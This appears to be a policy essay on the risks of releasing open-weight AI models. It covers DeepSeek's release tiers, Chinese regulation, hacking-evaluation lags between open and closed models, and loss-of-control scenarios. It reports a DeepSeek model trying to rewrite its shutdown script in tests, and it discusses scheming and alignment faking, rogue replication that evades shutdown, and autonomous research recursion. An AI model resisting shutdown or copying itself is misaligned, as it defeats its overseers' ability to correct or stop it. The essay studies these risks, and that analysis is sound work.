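On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which for the first time included conditions under which it would not publish weights. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of these areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe three tiers:

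| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against its red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A documented margin of safety below its red lines |

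Before it releases weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its online service. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model. In one test, without the filters, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time, compared with 12% with them. Removing filters is still a milder test than retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

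The L1 tier applies the marginal-risk standard. Releasing an L1 model does not raise the highest level of ability available to the public, because a stronger open model already exists. But the threshold rises whenever another company releases a better one. A model that DeepSeek would have placed in L2 one day could fall into L1 the next because Moonshot had released a stronger one. DeepSeek's caution about such a model therefore depends partly on how cautious its competitors are.

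L3 is different because DeepSeek's red lines do not move when a competitor releases a model. The company will also record how much each release adds to the total risk as well as to the risk from existing models, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). A running total would reveal a series of 3% steps, but it would stop them only if the ethics committee were willing to refuse a release because of it. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release.

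These rules leave much to the company's discretion. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from the company's own management and teams. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. On December 4, the day after publication, the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). It is unclear whether DeepSeek has changed its mind or only taken down the file.

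#### Holding back models or abilities

Other Chinese companies have limited what they give away. In November 2026, Alibaba launched its largest new model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max, as a closed model. The news agency EFE (2026) reports that Alibaba had removed training data to limit the model's use in cyberattacks while keeping its defensive abilities. Alibaba still publishes smaller models, and TechNode reports that it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December.

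Tencent released an open model, Hy4, on November 4. The company had restricted the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Moonshot made a similar change to Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report. That report links the changes to several hacking incidents.

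These companies still publish weights, but they now give up some of their models' ability, or keep their best model private, because of what others might do with it. Filtering out texts about hacking may achieve little. A year earlier, DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing strong models without showing comparable tests.

### Will someone always release?

Publishing weights can make good business sense for a young company. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that DeepSeek's success showed Chinese start-ups how an open release could attract investment and talent. Publishing weights also eases their shortage of chips. Alibaba can hope that people who use its free Qwen models will buy its cloud services. The Chinese government benefits too, because these cheap models spread Chinese technology and put pressure on American companies' prices.

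Some of these reasons weaken as a company grows. An unknown start-up gains more from attention than it loses in sales, but a company with a well-known model and enough chips may earn more by selling access. Moonshot has moved towards this with its licence terms for large hosts. A serious attack involving a company's model could also drive away customers and prompt the government to intervene.

Commercial pressure does not always favour release. But each time an established developer withholds the weights of its best model, a newcomer that can afford to build a strong model may release its own weights to attract attention.

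#### Beijing's choice

Webster argues that the Chinese government certainly has the power, by legal or other means, to stop most of the leading open-weight developers at once. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance development and security for open models, although some observers took Xi's remark as a decision to keep releasing weights whatever the risk. In the same speech, Xi called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable, and he ended by urging better measures against loss of control. Webster also points out that the government has long insisted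 on pursuing development and security together, even when they conflict.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would lead to a ban. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to organise a revolt would have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor users. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely trigger. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide they are too dangerous to release.

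The Chinese government has since taken steps that would make a restriction easier. In July it talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites or other online services. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

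China's commerce ministry cited the misuse of AI to write malicious software as one reason for the controls, which also serve the country's rivalry with the United States. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can stop open releases, though it is not doing so now.

A Chinese restriction on releasing weights could affect the date of a critical try even if it were imposed for reasons other than loss of control. If Beijing kept the best models at home to gain an advantage over American companies, an incautious operator abroad still couldn't get the weights. But a government that waits for a cyberattack on its own interests before restricting releases may act only after a developer has published weights that others can later make far more dangerous.

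#### Only capable developers count

A reckless developer cannot bring anything forward if its model is too weak. It matters only once it has weights that someone could eventually enhance to the critical level. Suppose there are three developers:

| Developer | Has weights that could become dangerous from | Willing to publish them from |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2027 | January 2030 |
| B | June 2027 | June 2027 |
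| C | March 2029 | March 2029 |

Developer A is the most capable but also the most cautious. B and C would both publish their weights as soon as they could, and B sets the date, June 2027, because it would be able to publish before C. Persuading C to stop would not change that date while B continues, but persuading B to stop would delay the release by 21 months, until C caught up. Efforts to slow releases should therefore concentrate on the leading open-weight developers, though the delay gained by stopping one depends on how far behind the next is.

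In 2026 the gap between the leading Chinese developers was small. Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek all published strong models within a few months of each other, so little time would probably have been gained if only one of them had held back. Holding back together might have gained more, because developers elsewhere seemed to be further behind. Inkling scored well below GLM 5.2, and Mistral's Large 4 was much smaller than Kimi K3.

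The premise that someone will always release weights is therefore too strong. A few companies can publish weights that match the best open models, and the Chinese government has power over most of those companies. But if it stopped them, American and European developers could catch up faster by starting from the Chinese weights already in circulation.

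## Will closed models reach dangerous capability first?

The fifth premise is that released weights would lead to a critical try that no closed model had already led to. The main objection to the argument is that closed models will always reach dangerous abilities first. If so, the premise is false, because the critical try would happen inside a company and the world would be warned before open models caught up. Measurements partly support this objection, since closed models have kept a lead of roughly two to ten months. It is less clear that people outside the companies would hear of a danger in time, or could do enough about it during that lead.

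### The case that companies go first

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected in August 2026 that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open ones. He said this had been true for several years and would probably remain so. If closed models turn out to be aligned and open ones dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. Even after that, Alexander expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers. He also writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

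The objection holds whether or not the company aligns its model. Suppose a company first runs a model with critical capability in January 2028, and people can get the same capability from open weights in July. If the company's model is misaligned, the catastrophe begins in January and the open weights make no difference. If the model is aligned, the world has passed the critical try and has six months to prepare for the open version.

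Closed developers can usually apply the methods that improve old weights to stronger models, so later gains in those weights don't refute the view that closed models will reach dangerous capability first. The reasoning training that worried Nesov, for example, appeared first in a closed model, o1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the closed models when it came out. The first critical try would involve released weights only if outsiders found an enhancement big enough to make up the whole lead, and closed developers missed it or chose not to use it.

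Alexander goes further and says that people can use today's open models but not improve on them. This is too strong, at least for companies with a lot of computing power, because Cursor did improve on Kimi K2.5. But Cursor's model still trailed the best closed models of the time, as one would expect if the objection is right.

### How far behind are open models at hacking?

The UK's AISI published its first measurement of the open-closed lag in July 2026. It gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Eighteen needed a technical background but little knowledge of security. Another 25 called for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

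GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the attacker does reconnaissance, breaks in through a website, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine, and finally copies out data. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

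On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than short tasks.

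AISI concluded that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Someone could therefore run V4-Pro on the network about seventy times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, though extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

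AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. This matters more here than in an ordinary comparison, because the argument concerns what determined people can extract from weights after months of work. AISI also warns that its results cover only hacking and don't support conclusions about other abilities.

#### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model. In July's joint British and American test, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step count understates how far K3 was from the end.

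But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, was deliberately built with a way through, and carried no penalty for setting off alarms.

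K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The agencies tested the models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

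The agencies tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, and the public can't use them in that state. K3's safeguards, however, did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An open model may therefore be the strongest one a criminal can freely use for hacking, even if a closed model is stronger.

K3 did much better on general tests than on these. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and work as an agent. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model in this way. If open developers depend on training on closed models' answers, that is another reason to expect them to stay behind.

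#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In December 2026, AISI reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with the closed models of June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. On one, called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few tries, that difference could easily be due to chance. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

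The Doing Life test simulates a small company that follows basic security advice and has antivirus software on every machine. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that a successful run cost about $42. The testers had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi as Moonshot supplied it.

Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" while the capability available to everyone has risen.

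The way Moonshot AI developed K3.1 Pro makes the lag harder to interpret. Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. If outsiders can restore that ability, the weights are closer to the closed models than AISI's tests indicate. Moonshot also made the model by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, and K3's weights had been public since July, so another company with enough chips could in principle have begun similar training.

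### How far behind are they in general?

*Open-weight models* collects several measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model at the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

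Raschka used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and measured the lag in days. For each open-weight release, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model.

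The lag therefore grows by one day every day and drops whenever someone publishes stronger weights. The average lag doesn't show the low points, when released weights are most likely to overtake closed models.

By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model on December 3 was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, the lag on this index would roughly double from three months to six, at least at first.

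Results for narrower abilities vary. Epoch AI tested models' visual reasoning with photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture and found open models about seven months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured hacking ability with a version of Epoch's index made up of security tests. The best open model in October 2026 was Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability | Lag |
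|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
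| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months, from June to November |

There is no clear trend in these numbers. The hacking lag measured by AISI has shortened since 2025, while the general lag measured by Epoch AI has grown slightly. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models would catch up with closed ones on December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's count was 93 days.

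Alexander's six-month figure is a little long for general ability and about right for hacking. None of these measurements directly covers autonomous replication or AI research, the abilities closest to a critical try. An open-weight developer that concentrated on one of these abilities might be much closer to the closed models in it than on a broad index.

#### Models that nobody outside has seen

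All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. The leading closed developers also sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons.

If a company keeps a model to itself for three months before launch, and an open model matches it four months after launch, the open model is seven months behind. This longer lag strengthens the case that the critical try would come with a closed model. But it doesn't give the public any more warning, because the public learns of the closed model no earlier than launch.

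### How released weights could still come first

Closed models will keep their lead only if their developers keep advancing. Suppose those developers all become worried in January 2028 and agree not to run anything more capable until they understand alignment better. If open models are five months behind and keep improving at the same pace, they will catch up in June. A longer pause would leave the next step, and perhaps the critical try, to whoever had downloaded the strongest weights.

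A five-month lead therefore also limits how long closed developers can pause for safety work before open developers catch up. They might be able to pause for longer if open developers train on the outputs of closed models, because the pause would deprive open developers of better outputs and slow them down too. But people could still improve weights they already had.

A leak could remove the lead without any pause. In February 2023, Meta let selected researchers apply for a Llama model that it had not released to the public. Within a week, someone had posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum, as *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* recounts. The case shows how quickly a lead can disappear, but it is a poor guide to how well a company would protect its most valuable model, because Meta had chosen to share those weights with many people.

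### Would the companies warn anyone?

Closed models' lead protects people only if someone outside the company learns what the company has found. In 2025, Dickson doubted that companies would report such findings. He thought Anthropic probably had the strongest commitments to disclosure, but even Anthropic's policy promised only summaries of its tests on deployed models. Under such a policy, a company could see a model try to escape during development and not report it.

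Experts might also dispute a warning. When researchers published evidence in late 2024 that leading models could scheme or pretend to be aligned, other researchers disagreed about whether it was worrying, and senior policymakers hardly reacted. A company that wanted to keep going could easily have found experts to support it.

The warnings have worked better for hacking than Dickson feared. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and international warnings followed. Seven months later, the public could download a model that matched a closed one from June, so defenders had some notice.

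A clear warning about loss of control would be harder to get than one about cyberattacks. An outside tester can count how many steps of an attack a model completes, and a company that sells security tools may even want to advertise the score. Signs of misalignment are often ambiguous, and the company that finds them has a commercial reason to interpret them favorably. The most important evidence might also come from a model that no outsider has been allowed to test.

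Governments could reduce this problem by inspecting closed models before release. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for hacking risk, but as of August 2026 it left out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If closed models reach dangerous capability first, they are the right place to look for early warning. But governments that review only closed models won't learn when the same ability has become available to everyone.

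### Is the lead long enough?

Even a prompt and honest warning would leave only a few months to act. Dickson considers less than a year far too short for governments to negotiate and enforce a worldwide limit on open models. He cites SB-1047, a California bill whose fairly modest rules for open models met fierce industry opposition in 2024. A global rule would need the agreement of the United States, China and other powers that struggle to agree. Alexander is less worried because he expects the first serious harms to provoke a ban.

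Technical defences can change faster than law, but they depend on many people acting. A critic quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The hospital may have to test each software update on machines that patients depend on, or may have no update to install because the supplier has gone out of business.

Security fixes can even help attackers for a while, because software makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. In this case the defenders already had the fixes, and their problem was getting them to users quickly enough.

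Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. That may be true of similar attacks, but it is less reassuring against an AI system that nobody has faced before, because defenders have to be ready the first time.

### Can stronger aligned models protect everyone else?

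One researcher replied to Dickson's 2025 post that the world would be better off if some developers had aligned or controlled their models, even while others were building misaligned ones without safeguards. This would help most if the careful developers were also the more powerful ones. Their models could defend against attacks by the misaligned models, compete with them for resources, and do research faster.

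This version of the objection is stronger because it doesn't rely on laws or on human institutions reacting within six months. D, the level of ability that the world's defences can't contain, might rise as quickly as closed models improve if those models can repair software, search for intruders and design vaccines. Defenders would also have more computing power. Anyone who downloads published weights still needs computers to run them, so a lone operator might run a few copies of a model while a large company runs a million copies of a better one.

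Kokotajlo has made a similar case in an exchange with Dickson. He expects superpowers to control closed models strong enough to neutralise any threat from open ones. He thinks the superpowers could act within weeks or months, because by then they would be using superintelligent systems throughout their economies and armed forces.

Dickson has two main objections. First, to neutralise every threat, a government would have to monitor people who use open models all over the world and be ready to use force against them. No country could do this alone, and many people would hate it. Second, the threats might come before the defenders. He pointed out in February 2026 that AI could already help people make biological weapons, while Kokotajlo's superintelligent defenders did not exist.

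The disagreement depends largely on the kind of attack. A few months' lead could be decisive in protecting a computer network, because a stronger model can find the same flaws as a weaker one and repair them first. That lead could be nearly useless against a pathogen, since defenders have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and a stronger model can't speed up the body's response to it.

The reply also assumes that the closed models are aligned, or at least under control. If every developer has failed at alignment and the leading company hasn't noticed, no one can rely on its models for protection from open ones.

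### The first try and the deadline

Much of this dispute comes from treating two dates as one. The first is the date of the critical try. The second is the date when people who take no precautions can run equally capable systems, so the world's defences must work by then. Open release may bring the second date forward without changing the first.

Suppose again that a company runs a model of critical capability in January 2028, and that it is aligned. The world survives, but this does nothing to align a system that somebody else later makes from different weights. With open release, such a system arrives in July 2028. Without it, others would have to build their own. Yudkowsky estimated that five more developers would reach the same level two years after the first, which would be January 2030. Open release then gives the defenders eighteen fewer months, though it made no difference to the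 critical try.

In the two-line model, the less time defenders have, the faster they must raise D. Suppose the dangerous systems have an ability of 90 and D is 84 in January 2028, so defenders must raise it by 6 points. That takes 3 points a year if they have two years, or 12 points a year if they have six months. If the company also waits three of those six months before telling anyone, and no work starts until then, they need 24 points a year.

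| Warning given | Dangerous systems widely available | Rise in D needed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | January 2030 | 3 points a year |
| January 2028 | July 2028 | 12 points a year |
| April 2028 | July 2028 | 24 points a year |

If the fastest possible rise is 10 points a year, the defenders succeed only if there is no open release. A developer that published the weights early in 2028 would pass a point of no return that day, even though a closed model had already got through the critical try. The steady lead of closed models is strong evidence against the fifth premise as it stands, but it doesn't rule out this second way for a release to do irreversible harm.

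## Would a dangerous capability in released weights be a critical try?

A released model can cross a capability threshold without becoming a critical try. For example, a model at OpenAI's High threshold in biology would be dangerous, but people could survive and respond to many of the attacks it might help with.

Dangerous weights could lead to a disaster that nobody could survive and correct if a person misused the model, someone used it to build a stronger system, or the model itself acted against people. Misuse is the most likely of these to do harm soon, but the harm would probably be smaller at first. Building a much stronger system best fits Yudkowsky's idea of a critical try, but it takes a great deal of computing power. In 2026, researchers showed that open-weight models can copy themselves from machine to machine, but the conditions were easy and the models were far too weak to defeat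 humanity.

### Misuse

A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is doing what its user asked, so misuse isn't strictly a failure of alignment. But a large enough attack could be just as impossible to correct.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that smaller attacks would come first and provoke a reaction. He thinks societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, often too strongly, once one begins. He expects governments to ban open-weight models after criminals use them for hacking and do billions of dollars of damage, long before hackers can bring down the internet. He expects the same of bioterrorism. The median bioterrorist attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two,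 and governments will panic then.

Hacking is already following this course to some extent. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that two security firms had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. By November, after several hacking incidents, Tencent and Moonshot were limiting their open models' hacking abilities. Those limits were voluntary and partial, a much weaker reaction than the ban Alexander predicts.

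#### Rare attempts

Alexander concedes that bioterrorism might be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody attempts an attack while AI is making attacks somewhat more effective but not yet catastrophic. If attempts happen at random, at an average of r a year, and this period lasts T years, then

chance of no attempt during the period = e^(−rT)

The attempt rates below are invented:

| Average rate of attempts | Period of six months | Period of two years |
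|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 78% | 37% |
| Two a year | 37% | 2% |
| Six a year | 5% | Almost zero |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move the world down the table. He also thinks hacking alone will get people's attention. But not every attempt would serve as a warning, because the police might arrest someone early and never learn that an AI model had helped.

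The argument also assumes that the harm grows gradually, which is more plausible for anthrax than for a contagious disease. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that biological agents replicate, so a small release can grow into a worldwide calamity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise, yet it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Sarin does not spread between people, however. Someone trying to create a contagious pathogen may fail completely several times and then start an epidemic, without a smaller attack in between that would frighten a government.

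#### What a ban would leave behind

Alexander's argument is mainly about the next release. A ban after the first serious attack would stop developers from publishing stronger weights, but everyone would keep the weights they already had, and people would go on improving them.

Suppose serious harm begins when people can get a capability score of 70 from the best public weights, and catastrophe becomes possible at 90. Governments ban new releases as soon as the first serious attack happens. If later methods can raise the existing weights' score only to 85, the ban has worked. If they can raise it to 95, the ban came too late, and the point of no return may already have passed unless other defences improve in time. Early harms are therefore a useful warning only if the weights already in circulation have limited room to improve.

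### Would steady releases prevent a surprise?

Some people who worry about AI takeover are fairly relaxed about open weights because they think regular releases prevent a large build-up of untested capability. When a developer publishes a model, many people try to misuse it, some with the worst instructions they can think of, so the world learns what the model can do while its abilities are still modest. A closed model might become much more dangerous without causing any visible harm, because its developer blocks the worst requests and nobody outside can remove the safeguards. On this view, open models that trail closed ones by a few months cause a series of small disasters that society can learn from.

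This would be a benefit of open release, but misusers can test a model only with the methods they have at the time. People who tried to misuse open models in the summer of 2024 learned nothing about what reasoning training would later add to the same weights.

Whether a new method would defeat the argument depends on how many points it adds. In the example above, visible harm begins at 70 and catastrophe at 90, which leaves a warning band of 20 points. If the weights start at 60 and gain 12 points a year, they reach 70 after ten months and 90 after thirty, so the world has twenty months to react. After eight months, the weights are at 68. If someone then publishes a method that adds 25 points, the weights go straight to 93 and there is no warning period. A method that added only 10 points would take them to 78 and leave a year before catastrophe at the old pace.

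Past jumps give some idea of the scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best models in a basic scaffold with the best agents outsiders had built around them, on a test of fixing software faults. The gap was largest in late 2024, when outside scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in a basic scaffold generally failed to match the best agent built on the previous generation. On this test, outside scaffolding therefore improved results by at least as much as a generation of model development, although the gap later narrowed.

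A jump that size would defeat the argument only if the warning band were narrower than about one generation. New methods also usually take time to spread. Others have to work out the details and pay for the training, and their first attempts often get only part of the gain. DeepSeek needed about four months to follow OpenAI's o1 with an open reasoning model. During a delay like that, companies and researchers would probably see the new ability before most criminals had it.

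Continuous release therefore makes a surprise less likely but doesn't rule one out. It works best against dangers that many people are trying to cause, such as fraud and hacking. It works less well against rare attacks, and worst against a system that has a reason to hide what it can do.

### Building something stronger

Alexander adds in a footnote that he was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to be open about its work. At the time, the objectors imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who had them run their own frontier laboratory. He finds the present situation less frightening because the holder of an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it".

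People clearly can improve a given model, as s1, PostTrainBench and Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 showed. But Alexander's remark is close to the truth if it means that most people can't use the weights to build the next generation of AI. The amount of computing power needed differs enormously:

| Goal | Example | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring out reasoning in a mid-sized model | s1 | About 7 H100-hours, or roughly $20 |
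| Specialise several small models | Intology's Locus | More than 4,000 H100-hours, or at least $10,000 |
| Greatly improve a very large model at programming | Cursor's Composer 2.5 | More than five times the compute used to train the original weights |

A hobbyist working alone can afford the first of these, and a small firm can afford the second. Only companies and governments with a lot of chips can do the third.

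#### Automated research

The most worrying way to build something stronger would be to have AI systems do the research. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion when the process is fully autonomous. In their illustration, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of a full-speed recursion. They also warn that there may be only one chance to get it right, since nobody could go back to a safer configuration afterwards. This is very close to Yudkowsky's description of a critical try.

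A rough calculation shows what the copies would need. Suppose an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3 could do such research, which K3 itself can't. Its weights nearly fill twenty H100 chips, so allow thirty-two to leave room for working memory, and suppose each group of thirty-two can run fifty copies at once. Then 10,000 copies need

(10,000 ÷ 50) × 32 = 6,400 chips

At $2.50 per chip-hour, this comes to $16,000 an hour, or about $140 million a year. The copies' training experiments would cost extra, possibly far more. A large company or government could pay this, but a hobbyist couldn't, and a cloud provider would notice the order.

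Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They cite analyses finding a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. Unlike an algorithm, a chip is a physical object that inspectors can count. Sellers would need a licence for each sale and would report every resale, and officials would visit data centres. The chips could also check their location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad.

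But chip controls can only limit how much others train published weights further and how many copies they run, not their access to abilities the weights already have. Hendrycks and colleagues say that weights capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction proliferate irreversibly once published, and they propose an international ban on releasing models as good as expert virologists, regardless of chip controls.

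#### Computation for each answer

Computing power would be a stronger barrier if the best performance always required a lot of computation for each answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that rapid growth in this kind of computation would make open weights less important. Someone could download the model for free but would still have to pay to run it. If a task took $1 million of computation, the weights would be of little use to a person with $10,000.

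Ord distinguishes this from using the extra computation during training. A developer can let a model think for a long time about many problems, then train it to reach the same answers more quickly. The developer does the heavy computing once, and every later user benefits. If the training works, the improved model can think for a long time again and produce even better answers to train on. Ord thinks this could lead to a form of recursive self-improvement.

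For published weights, this means the barrier depends on what the people with chips do. Suppose one wealthy laboratory spends $100 million on improving an open model. Everyone else still faces that cost unless the laboratory publishes the new weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, its improved version of K3.

The computing barrier is also much lower for someone who only wants to use a dangerous ability. A successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's simulated company cost about $42. The need for computing power therefore does little to prevent hacking with released weights, though it makes it much harder for weak actors to build a far more capable system. The incautious operator in the fourth premise would have to be rich to build one, at least for the next few years.

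### Acting without a person

An AI system could also act against people without anyone intending it to. To survive its operator's attempts to shut it down, it would probably need to copy itself to machines the operator doesn't control. A closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer, but an open-weight model's weights are already public.

In 2024, METR described rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate kind of threat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then divided autonomous replication into parts for a test called RepliBench (2025), which covered obtaining money and computers, getting hold of weights, installing them and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds of task when it had ten attempts at each, but AISI never asked a model to complete the whole process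 in this test. Across AISI's replication tests, the best success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models still could not reliably complete some key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. An AI system that can break into computers doesn't need to pass those checks.

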